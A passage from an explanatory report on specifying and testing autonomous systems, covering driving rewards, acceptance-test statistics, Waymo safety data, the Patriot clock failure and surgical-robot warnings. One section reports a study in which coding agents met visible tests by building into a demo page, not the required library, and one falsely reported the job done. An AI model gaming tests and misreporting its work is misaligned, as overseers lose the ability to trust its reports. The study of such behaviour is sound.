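The same numbers show how the reward trades safety against time. Waiting ten seconds longer for a gap in the traffic loses 0.5 points, and the difference between a success and a crash is 10.9. The reward therefore favours a riskier gap that saves ten seconds as long as it adds less than 0.5 / 10.9, or about 4.6%, to the chance of a crash. No human driver would knowingly accept that. The penalty of 10 gives little protection, even though it is ten times the prize for success. To make driving break even at one crash per 100,000 successful crossings, the designers would need a penalty of about 180,000.

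The strictest of the nine reward functions broke even at about one crash per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. These results depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but most of the designs would still fail under much gentler assumptions. The results also describe what the rewards favoured, which may differ from how the trained cars drove.

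Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A program that is still learning crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a huge penalty, it may learn simply to stay where it is. *DriveMind* (2025), a paper on training simulated cars, reports that one learning algorithm settled at speeds near zero when trained with a baseline reward that only punished collisions. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest beginning with a car that already drives tolerably, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Either way, the penalty in the final objective should reflect how bad a crash really is.

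They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, as well as results. These habits are reasonable but sometimes conflict with the goal. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

These early findings are about research simulators, not the cars on the road today. Later work has added more goals but hasn't settled how to weigh them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for safety, progress, comfort and obeying rules. One of them is a small bonus for each moment without a collision, which a car could presumably keep earning while parked.

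The check still turns up low crash penalties. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, gives 1 point for reaching the goal. A collision loses between 0 and 3 points, chosen at random in training, plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. Ignoring smaller penalties, a car that crashes at 10 metres per second and ends its trip loses between 1 and 4 points, so driving breaks even at between one and four successful trips per crash. The researchers may have good reasons for training with mild penalties, but nobody should use such a reward unchanged as the objective for a real car.

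Other researchers are looking for ways to check a reward before relying on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, and cautions that the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences are not their real ones. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares driving agents of the same design, trained on the same data with three different rewards, in 50 recorded traffic scenarios. The content of the reward changed which parts of the scene the agents attended to. A developer could use the same kind of comparison to check, for instance, whether a car trained under a new reward still monitors pedestrians.

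### Passing the tests without doing the job

Coding agents raise the same problem in another form, because they often work to pass a set of tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examines what happens when the tests cover only part of what the customer asked for.

Researchers gave two commercial coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in a different programming framework. The instructions required a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call, and explicitly ruled out a single self-contained demonstration. A set of 222 tests, whose code the agents could not see, checked whether the new table behaved like the old one. Since a library does nothing visible by itself, the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it.

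In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and they delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see which ones failed. Eleven of these runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161. But in seven of the 12, the agent had put at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One agent wrote no library and produced a single file of 1,758 lines, then reported that the job was done.

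The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed after they switched off the library's resizing code. In a run where the page actually used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The study is small, with one task, two agents and three runs for each combination, and newer models have since replaced both. With the tests available, the agent running GPT-5.5 did this in five of six runs and the one running Claude in two of six. The study still shows that an agent can neglect a requirement stated plainly in its instructions if the measure of success doesn't include it. Adding a test that installs the library in a fresh page would be a better remedy than hiding the tests, which would help little because the agents that worked without them left 33 to 74 behaviours unfinished.

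Such problems also occur outside controlled studies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on live websites. The cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

### Stating the intent and explaining it back

The procurer knows, or can find out, what the goal is for and when the usual rule should not apply, so it has to state both the intent and the exceptions. For a car, that means saying that people cross the road anywhere, that the car may cross a solid line to pass an obstruction if the other lane is clear, and how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid hitting one person. The developer knows what the software will do and must describe this in words the procurer can understand, including what happens when no rule fits the situation. Burton and colleagues also discuss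 a "responsibility gap", in which nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve moral blame, but they add that negligent ignorance is no excuse.

Explaining back takes little effort and would probably have caught the worst of Uber's rules. Suppose a developer had told Uber's driving instructors, "If the software changes how it classifies an object, it ignores where the object has been. It doesn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If it needs to brake very hard, it waits a second first, and if it can't avoid the crash, it won't brake hard at all." Any of them could have objected. The method works less well for a neural network, which has no explicit rules like these to explain. The developer can explain the reward instead, preferably as a trade-off. "Saving ten seconds is worth a 4.6% risk of a crash" is much easier to dispute than a table of weights.

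Scoring recordings of expert behaviour against the rules or the reward can uncover exceptions that nobody remembered to state. If a careful driver loses points for moving away from a cyclist, the objective probably needs changing. But the recording may omit whatever the expert was responding to. To compare AI Clinician's advice with doctors' recorded decisions, its developers had to assume that doctors decide only on the patient's present state as the record shows it, although doctors also examine the patient and know the history. Recordings also cannot show what would have happened if someone had followed the machine's advice.

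Explicit prohibitions suit the few outcomes that are almost never acceptable, such as a robot pulling on a person's hair. They are easy to state and test, but they need exceptions, as the solid line example shows. A badly chosen prohibition, such as Uber's rule against hard braking in an unavoidable crash, can also do harm. The coding agents broke a prohibition in seven of 12 runs, so a buyer should not rely on one that nothing enforces or checks.

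Leaving unclear cases to a person makes sense when there is time. An agent about to submit a form on a live website can stop and ask, and the delay does little harm. A doctor has time to consider advice about a drip, although Burton and colleagues worry that busy clinicians will come to accept such advice without thinking. In Tempe, the operator had about a second to react and received no alert. Uber had also recently cut its crews from two people to one, which left the operator to watch the road alone for long stretches. It went back to two after the crash. The specification for a fast machine should define what the machine can safely do by itself while it waits for an answer.

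If none of this is enough, the buyer can narrow the operating conditions, as it can to compensate for a weak sensor. Burton and colleagues note that most current ways of closing the gap do this. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, for example, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 mph.

For most systems, it seems sensible to start with explaining back, because it takes only a few meetings, and to add replay where recordings exist. Prohibitions and human decisions can then cover the cases these two methods reveal.

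### When the objective is not to blame

A learning program can cause an accident either because it was pursuing the wrong goal or because it failed to achieve a good one. Knox and colleagues complain that many of the papers they reviewed report how often the cars crashed but not how much reward they collected, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart.

They suggest testing the objective by changing the behaviour that went wrong as little as possible until it becomes acceptable, then calculating the reward for both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the objective probably encouraged it. Suppose that a car trained on the intersection reward waits ten seconds too long at an empty crossing. The wait costs it 0.5 points, so the reward discouraged the behaviour and the developer should look at the training or the sensors. If the same car squeezes through a gap with a 3% risk of a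 crash to save ten seconds, it gains 0.5 points and loses only about 0.33 on average, so the objective is at fault.

Investigators also need to rule out explanations other than a badly specified objective. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish badly specified objectives from harmful use by people and from unexpected generalisation, in which a system applies what it has learned to situations where it doesn't hold. A single accident is especially weak evidence of a bad objective, because even a car with a sound objective will crash occasionally. The evidence in the Tempe case is much stronger than the crash alone, because investigators identified the rules that discarded the woman's path and held back the brakes.

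## Choosing tests and deciding whether to accept the system

Once the developer has chosen the sensors and written the rules, somebody has to check whether the finished system meets the specification, and the procurer has to decide whether to accept it. Nobody can test a patrol robot in every building under all night-time conditions, so the decision depends on a sample of tests. Well-chosen tests can expose a fault that hundreds of badly chosen ones would miss.

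### Components, combinations and whole scenarios

A unit test checks one component by itself. To test the patrol robot's person detector, a developer could collect infrared images, have people mark every human in them, and count how many humans the detector misses and how many it reports that aren't there. Grimm and colleagues note that such a test can allow some errors, so the detector can pass if both error rates stay within stated limits. Unit tests can also cover known weaknesses, such as whether the robot detects when the light is too bright for its laser.

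Unit tests miss how components affect each other. Smart and colleagues give the example of a passer-by whom the robot sees through a window. To ignore this person, the robot has to detect them and then determine that they are beyond the wall, which depends on its estimate of its own position on the building's plan. Even if the detector is excellent and the positioning software meets its requirement of half-metre accuracy, the robot may wrongly classify someone on the pavement as inside the warehouse and raise the alarm.

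An integration test runs the components together to find errors of this kind, including actions in the wrong order or at the wrong time. It can still miss an unusual sequence. *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes a military targeting device that reset its coordinates after a battery change, which led soldiers to call a fatal air strike on themselves. Changing the battery and reading the coordinates may each have worked perfectly. A tester would have had to change the battery in the middle of a task to find the fault.

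A scenario test runs the whole system from beginning to end, for example through the intruder scenario. It is the most likely of the three to reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. Hollander mentions a delivery robot that stood still and kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. A test that only counted collisions would have passed the robot, but someone watching the scenario would probably have noticed the problem.

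Scenarios are expensive to stage, and when the system fails one, it may be unclear which part caused the failure. They also contain only what somebody thought to include. One of Cruise's robotaxis met a fire engine that was running a red light on the wrong side of the road, a situation few people would have thought of. Hollander therefore recommends mixing many conditions at random and looking for near misses as well as crashes. He founded a company that sells software for doing this, but the advice seems sound.

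After any change to the software, the developer should repeat the old tests, known as regression tests, at all three levels. For example, a retrained detector that recognises more crouching people may also have started to mistake warm machines for people.

### A robot tested on moonless Friday nights

Smart and colleagues imagine a security robot whose developer collected all its test data on moonless Friday nights, when few people were around. A human guard trained on those nights would cope with a full moon on a Monday, but the robot might not, because moonlight changes the colours in its images and may confuse the person detector. A unit test with moonlit images would have exposed the problem.

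A larger number of people causes different problems. The detector may merge several people into one. Or it may find them all, but the robot may then fail to approach each of them, a fault that only a combined test would reveal. The developer might also have tested groups on dark nights and single people in moonlight, but never a group in moonlight.

Testing on more Fridays would not solve any of these problems. A developer could truthfully report 500 successful nights to a procurer who had no reason to ask what the moon was like on those nights.

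### Covering the patrol robot's conditions

To avoid such gaps, the parties can list the conditions that matter and the values that each can take:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | Lights on, dim, moonlight, dark |
| Pose | Standing, sitting, lying down |
| Group size | One, two, three or more |
| Layout | Five arrangements of shelves and equipment |
| Guard's schedule | Hourly, irregular |

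This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 360 combinations. The Friday data, with one kind of lighting and one group size, could cover at most 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 of them. If each combination takes half an hour to set up and run, testing all 360 would take 180 hours.

A common compromise is to cover every pair of values at least once. For example, one test has a group in moonlight, and another has a person lying down in layout 4. Each test covers only one of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of layout and lighting, so the set needs at least 20 tests.

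Twenty runs are also enough. The tester numbers the layouts *i* = 1 to 5 and the lighting states *j* = 1 to 4, and runs each pairing once. The remainder when *i* + *j* is divided by 3 determines the pose, the remainder when *i* + 2*j* is divided by 3 determines the group size, and whether *i* + *j* is odd or even determines the guard's schedule. Every pair of values then appears in at least one run, and the work takes 10 hours instead of 180.

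However, if the robot fails only with one particular combination of layout, lighting state and pose, these 20 tests have one chance in three of including it. Covering every set of three values would take at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 tests. The procurer should therefore add any combination that looks especially dangerous or common. The method also covers only the listed values, so if none of the five layouts has a forklift across an aisle, no test will include one.

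### How many trials an acceptance test needs

The coverage tests are meant to find faults, but running each combination once gives little information about how often the robot succeeds. A robot that detects exactly 80% of intruders would miss about four intruders in 20 tests even if no combination were especially hard. To check the 80% requirement, the procurer needs an acceptance test with a pass mark.

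If the robot's true detection rate is *R*, the chance that it detects *n* intruders in a row is *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim at least 80% detection with 95% confidence, the procurer chooses *n* so that a robot at only 80% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

0.8<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 ≈ 13.4.

The robot must therefore detect 14 intruders out of 14. If the test allows up to *k* misses, the condition becomes

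Σ<sub>*i*=0</sub><sup>*k*</sup> [*n*! / (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!)] × 0.2<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.8<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> ≤ 0.05.

With two misses allowed, 29 trials give 0.052, which is slightly too high, and 30 give 0.044. The two tests protect the procurer about equally well, but they treat good robots differently:

| True detection rate | Passes 14 trials, no misses | Passes 30 trials, up to two misses |
|---|---|---|
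| 80% | 4% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% | 41% |
| 95% | 49% | 81% |

The short test would reject half of the robots that detect 95% of intruders. A developer confident in its product should prefer to pay for the longer test.

The parties have to choose the test before they start. Suppose the robot misses once in the first 14 trials, and the developer then proposes continuing to 30 trials and allowing two misses in total. A robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing under this arrangement, so the procurer no longer has 95% confidence that the robot's success rate is above 80%.

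The limit on false alarms takes longer to test. To show with the same confidence that the robot raises no more than one false alarm per 100 patrols, it has to complete 299 patrols without a false alarm (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up). At 25 minutes a patrol, that is about 125 hours.

All these figures assume that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. If most intruders come alone and in the dark, most of the trials should be like that, so the 20 coverage tests are a poor substitute. The developer also shouldn't know when or where the intruder will appear. The Aegis crews, who could guess when a trial was about to start, had an easier task than they would have in combat.

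### Why road mileage is slow evidence

The same formula explains why car makers can't simply drive until everyone is satisfied. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

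*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. The calculation is the same as for the 14 intruders, but the failure is roughly 18 million times rarer.

This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

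*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists other estimates of how many miles automated cars must drive to show that they are better than human drivers. The estimates range from 5 billion miles (RAND and Volvo) to 30 billion (Mobileye), partly because they assume different amounts of improvement over human drivers. The paper's objection is that they all rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, and Kalra and Paddock recommend the normal approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures.

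Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. At the reported American rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

### What 271 million driverless miles support

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles with a trained operator in the car. Its successor, Waymo, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. The total is higher by now, but the published comparison with human drivers covers only the miles through June.

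This mileage is weak evidence about deaths. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all of Waymo, gives the American death rate in 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles. At that rate the threshold falls to about 250 million miles. Waymo has driven farther than that, but would meet the threshold only if there had been no deaths, and its comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would show a rate no higher than 1.10 per 100 million miles. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise that limit to 1.75. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city streets.

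The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies about three crashes instead of 58. Even with a count as small as three, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, and some of its choices favour it. It raises the human rate for all injuries to allow for crashes not reported to the police, and it leaves a crash out of its own serious-injury count if it can't get the police report in time. But it doesn't adjust the human serious-injury rate for unreported crashes, which works against it. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found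 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they work.

This conclusion doesn't apply to driving in snow, which these cities rarely have, or to other companies. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous comparison. American rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders usually can't calculate a crash rate. A low average rate also doesn't rule out a specific fault, such as driving into a flooded lane.

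The evidence also came after the cars were on the road. Waymo says that it uses its crash comparisons to check earlier judgements, not to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, so that decision needs other evidence.

### Scenario databases, simulation and staged trials

A scenario database is a shared collection of situations with the expected behaviour for each. Grimm and colleagues suggest that these databases could work like product standards for cribs and car seats, which gain a new rule when a new kind of accident happens. A second vacuum-cleaner company could then learn from the first one's accident involving hair. However, developers can tune a system to a published test, so the procurer should keep some scenarios private.

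Simulation allows a developer to run thousands of variations of each scenario, including ones too dangerous to stage. It is also a good way to test the edge of the operating conditions. Hollander points out that a car approved only for dry weather still needs a test of what it does when snow begins to fall. The patrol robot needs a similar test of what it does when the sun rises before a patrol ends and blinds the laser. The developer should be able to repeat a simulated run exactly, since otherwise it may be unable to find the cause of a failure.

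Staged field trials use the real machine with real people. The patrol robot might start in an empty building, then work beside a guard, then patrol one wing alone. Trials reveal problems that nobody put into the simulator, but they are slow, and the early stages tend to be easy. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study of an automated taxi service in San Francisco. The service's early test areas had a lower crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, the mix of streets it drove on was more than 30% riskier than average for human drivers. A good record at one stage therefore justifies starting the next stage but doesn't justify skipping it.

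It makes sense for most buyers to take situations from the database, vary them in simulation and use field trials to check whether the simulation is right.

### Checking the simulator

Smart and colleagues ask how to validate a simulator's results but don't answer the question. A simulator can inaccurately model the sensors, how people behave, or how the machine moves.

One likely error is treating repeated misses as independent, as with the pass reader. Suppose the robot passes an intruder three times, and unit tests show that the detector misses a person 30% of the time. The simulator will calculate a detection rate of 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. But if the missed people are crouching behind a shelf, the robot may miss them on every pass. The real rate could then be as low as 70%, and the procurer would accept a robot that falls far short of the requirement.

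The developer therefore has to compare the simulator with physical runs of the same scenarios, excluding any runs it used to adjust the simulator. The comparison should cover the intermediate steps as well as the result, because two errors can cancel out and still give the right result. The developer should compare the raw sensor readings, the distance at which the robot detects the person, the time it takes to react, and what it then does.

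The comparison should also include runs in which the real robot fails, because a simulator that reproduces only the successes is useless for finding faults. In the example, the simulator predicts about half a miss on average in 20 staged runs, so six misses would be ample reason to stop trusting it. A simulator that is accurate for one warehouse may not be accurate for another with glass walls, so the developer should repeat at least part of the comparison when the site changes.

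### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. For the patrol robot, one claim might be that it detects at least 80% of lone intruders in the dark. The evidence would be 30 trials with two misses, and the assumptions would include that the building has no glass partitions and no shelves above a stated height. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) stresses that such an argument is useful only in its intended context. A buyer whose building has a glass partition can see from the assumptions that the evidence doesn't cover that building.

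The main danger is that the developer, who writes the case, wants to make the sale. A long document can look convincing even when little evidence supports its crucial claim. The reader should look for the weakest piece of evidence and ask what would follow if it were wrong.

The current standards differ in how much they prescribe. ISO 21448, the car makers' standard on shortcomings in a vehicle's functions, sets out a process for reducing both the hazardous scenarios that the developer knows about and those it has not yet discovered. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many hazards that the case should cover, but sets no pass mark for the system's performance.

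International rules come closer to a conventional examination. UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, sets specific requirements, such as how the car must respond when another vehicle cuts in. In countries that apply the regulation, authorities check that a car meets these requirements before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers have traditionally certified their own vehicles. The UN's broader rules for automated driving, drafted for a vote in 2026, rely more on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, along with track tests, road tests and monitoring after the launch.

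Certification in the strict sense means that an independent body checks the system against regulations, as Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues explain in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). They found that most standards at the time included little on autonomy or uncertainty. Standards now cover road vehicles better, but the buyer of a warehouse robot may still have to write many of the tests.

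A specific test is easier to enforce than a safety case, but it is also easier for an unsafe system to pass. A safety case can address hazards that no regulator foresaw, but it depends on its author's honesty and its assessor's skill. Buyers should ask for both where they can.

### Who runs the tests

The developer should run most of the tests, because it has the equipment and understands how the components are likely to fail. It should give the procurer the results, including the failures, and describe the test conditions in detail. For example, if a system was tested for 500 nights and all of them were Fridays, the description should say so.

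The buyer has to supply the use cases, meaning who will be in the building, when, and what they will be doing. The buyer also has to estimate how often each situation will occur, because the acceptance trials depend on those estimates.

The buyer also needs a way to test the system independently. Hollander considers the case where one company supplies the driving software and another builds the car. The car maker can't rely on the supplier's tests alone, because its sensors, vehicle and operating conditions are different, and it will bear most of the consequences of a failure. He would prefer the supplier to deliver the software with its whole test environment, which the car maker could then run and extend.

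A small firm that buys one patrol robot can't do this, but it can hire an evaluator or pay a few people to walk through the warehouse at night. Most warehouse owners can afford fourteen staged intrusions. The contract should give the buyer access to the test results, the right to run unannounced trials, and a new set of tests after each major update. Updates can introduce new faults, and a repair may not work, as happened with one of Waymo's software remedies.

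### How much testing is enough

A developer may object that nobody has defined "enough" testing, so nobody can fairly be blamed for doing too little. Hollander says that verification is never complete, and that engineers can only try to remove as much risk as possible with the time and money they have.

The objection is right that no single number will suit every system. But the parties don't need one. They need a way to decide whether to run the next test, and they can compare its cost with the harm it might prevent. Let *C* be the cost of the test, *p* the chance that the fault exists, *d* the chance that the test would reveal it, and *H* the harm that a fix would prevent, after subtracting the cost of the fix. The test is worth running if

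*C* < *p* × *d* × *H*.

The hardest of these to estimate is *p*. It often helps to turn the rule around and ask how unlikely the fault would have to be before skipping the test made sense:

*p* < *C* / (*d* × *H*).

The following figures for testing the robot vacuum cleaner on the long-haired wig are invented. The test costs $500 and has a 90% chance of revealing the fault. The company plans to sell 100,000 machines, and if they have the fault, one in 10,000 will catch somebody's hair, causing ten accidents. At $6,000 each, the accidents would cost $60,000. Subtracting $10,000 for a redesign makes *H* $50,000. The company can reasonably skip the test only if *p* is below about 1.1%, and nobody could be that confident before trying the machine on hair.

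When a fault could kill, the threshold is much lower. Suppose a track test costs $20,000, has an even chance of revealing a fault, and could prevent one death. If we value that death at $13 million, roughly the figure the US transport department uses, the developer should run the test unless *p* is below about 0.3%. Uber already had its motorised dummies, so testing the software against them would probably have cost even less.

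The rule makes it harder to say after an accident that the fatal case looked too improbable to test, because the developer has to write down *p* beforehand and the procurer can challenge it. Smart and colleagues similarly say that the parties must either run a required test or show that the potential harm doesn't justify the cost. The estimate of harm has to include bystanders, because they have no part in the contract and both parties would otherwise find it convenient to leave them out.

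The rule deals only with faults that somebody has thought of. Random scenario tests offer a rough guide to the rest. The number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of runs, approximates the chance that the next run will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This is known as the Good–Turing estimate. If 200 runs have produced six kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance is about 3%, which is far too high for a machine that will make thousands of patrols. The estimate works only if the runs resemble real use, and it doesn't measure how serious the next failure will be. But a developer that is still finding new kinds of failure every week has good reason to keep testing, even if that delays delivery.

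## Warning users, and deciding when a warning is not enough

After testing, a developer knows some of the conditions in which its system fails. It may be unable to fix all of them before delivery, so somebody has to tell the buyer and the users about the rest. A useful warning has four parts: the condition that causes trouble, what happens then, how the user can recognise the condition, and what to do about it. For the patrol robot, three warnings might look like this:

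| Condition | Consequence | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | The laser misses equipment, and the robot may hit it | The patrol runs past sunrise | End the patrol earlier or close the blinds |
| A pass in a metal case | The reader misses it, and the alarm sounds | The alarm follows a meeting with the guard | Take the pass out and hold it up |
| Shelves above the stated height | The robot can't detect a person behind them | Measure the shelves after every change | Check those aisles on foot |

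By contrast, the warning "The robot may fail to detect some people or objects" is true and covers all three cases, but a guard who has read it will do nothing differently. Smart and colleagues argue that broad disclaimers like this don't guide users accurately, and force them to accept a lot of risk if they want to use the product at all.

Specific warnings depend on testing. A car maker that has tested its car thoroughly on paved roads and found that it becomes unpredictable on grass can tell drivers to stay on paved roads, while one that never tested it on grass can offer only a disclaimer. A buyer who receives a vague warning should therefore ask what tests the maker ran.

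### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a small error in how the battery's computer kept time.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and limits the radar's search to that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part, using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about 0.000000095 seconds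 for each tenth counted. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the loss adds up to about a third of a second.

A third of a second matters a great deal when the target moves at several times the speed of sound:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

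GAO's distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the Scud speed given elsewhere in its report. The discrepancy makes little difference, because the system lost its target after about 20 hours and this battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had learned of the problem two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when the office that managed the Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials believed that the Israeli experience was unusual and that other crews did not run the system for so long. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way.

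The message didn't define "very long". Officials told GAO they had presumed no crew would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detail. They decided what users needed to know based on an untested belief about them. The belief had once been reasonable, since the Army designed the Patriot to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, however, the batteries generally stayed in permanent positions.

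The office already had the figures for a better message. The shift grew in proportion to time, reaching 20% after 8 hours, and a shift of 50% made tracking impossible, so the limit was 8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero. The office could have written: "After 20 hours of continuous running, the system cannot track a Scud. Check the time of your last restart. Restart at least every eight hours, while a neighbouring battery is covering you." Six batteries were protecting Dhahran, so this cover was probably available.

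The battery had been running for just over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its last restart must have been on about 21 February, the day of the message. The crew would have had most of a day to act before tracking failed, and roughly three more days when a restart would have restored it. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime, while *Machine Failing* says that the upgrade was not a priority. Both explanations may be true, but in either case a written instruction could have reached the crew much faster than the software.

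A restart would have given the crew a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the 28 soldiers, since Patriots often failed to destroy Scuds that they did track.

### From the developer to the procurer

The Patriot message went to the people operating the equipment. Developers also have to decide whether to warn the organisation that buys it. A court in Washington State considered this question in a case about a surgical robot.

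A surgeon remotely controls the instruments of the da Vinci System, made by Intuitive Surgical, so the system isn't autonomous. But *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017) involves the same chain of parties: a developer, a hospital that bought the machine, and a surgeon who used it. According to the state supreme court's opinion, Intuitive advised surgeons not to use the robot for prostate operations on obese patients (body mass index of 30 or more) or on people who had already had lower abdominal surgery. It also warned that the patient had to be tilted steeply, head down.

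In September 2008 a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center operated on Fred Taylor, who had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, the surgeon did not use the steep tilt. The surgeon was experienced in open surgery but had done only two operations of this kind with the robot, both under supervision, and this was his first unsupervised one. Taylor suffered a torn rectum, respiratory and kidney failure, and lasting nerve and muscle damage. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

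The surgeon, his practice and the hospital settled. At trial the jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon, and the company argued that it did not have to warn anyone else. It relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who passes on what they need to know.

The supreme court rejected this argument and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a doctor stands between the maker and the patient, but not between the maker and the hospital. State law requires warnings to come "with the product", and the hospital had bought the robot. The hospital also had its own duty to patients, including deciding which surgeons could use the robot. Owens compares this with aviation, where a manufacturer gives the manual to the airline as well as to the pilots.

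A second warning, to the hospital, could help even though the surgeon had already received the first and gone ahead, because the hospital could enforce the limits. Harrison let surgeons work alone after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the machine only after 150 to 250 operations. A hospital that knew the three limits could have required someone to check them before each surgeon's first unsupervised cases. The court did not find that Harrison would have done so, and it allowed a new jury to consider whether the surgeon's own negligence had relieved Intuitive of liability.

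The court also held that strict liability applies to inadequate warnings for such devices, so a maker can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Industry lawyers criticized the decision. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, calls it a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the duty, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considers it an outlier that courts in other states are unlikely to follow. The state's hospital association had also supported Intuitive, arguing that hospitals aren't best placed to choose a patient's procedure.

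That last argument has some merit, because a hospital administrator shouldn't overrule a surgeon on the basis of a manual. But setting a rule for beginners is different from choosing a treatment. Whatever the law requires elsewhere, a developer can send its warnings to the buyer at almost no cost, and the buyer should ask for them.

Warning users is also different from training them. By the time the case reached the supreme court, Taylor's side had dropped its claim that Intuitive had a duty to train. Smart and colleagues cite a Minnesota case in which an appeals court rejected a similar claim against an aircraft maker. A procurer whose staff need training should require it in the contract.

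### From the procurer to the end-user

Most drivers who use an automated system today use supervised driver assistance, which is Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the car monitors the road itself but can signal the driver to take over with a few seconds' notice.

Drivers learn about the limits of these systems from the name, the manual, the alerts and the way the car behaves, and these can contradict each other. The recall papers that include NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) also contain Tesla's manual-style description of its Autosteer feature, which restricts ordinary use to controlled-access highways and requires the driver's hands on the wheel at all times. NHTSA argues that the name "Autopilot" instead suggests a driver who is not in control. Other makers tend to use words like "assist" or "team".

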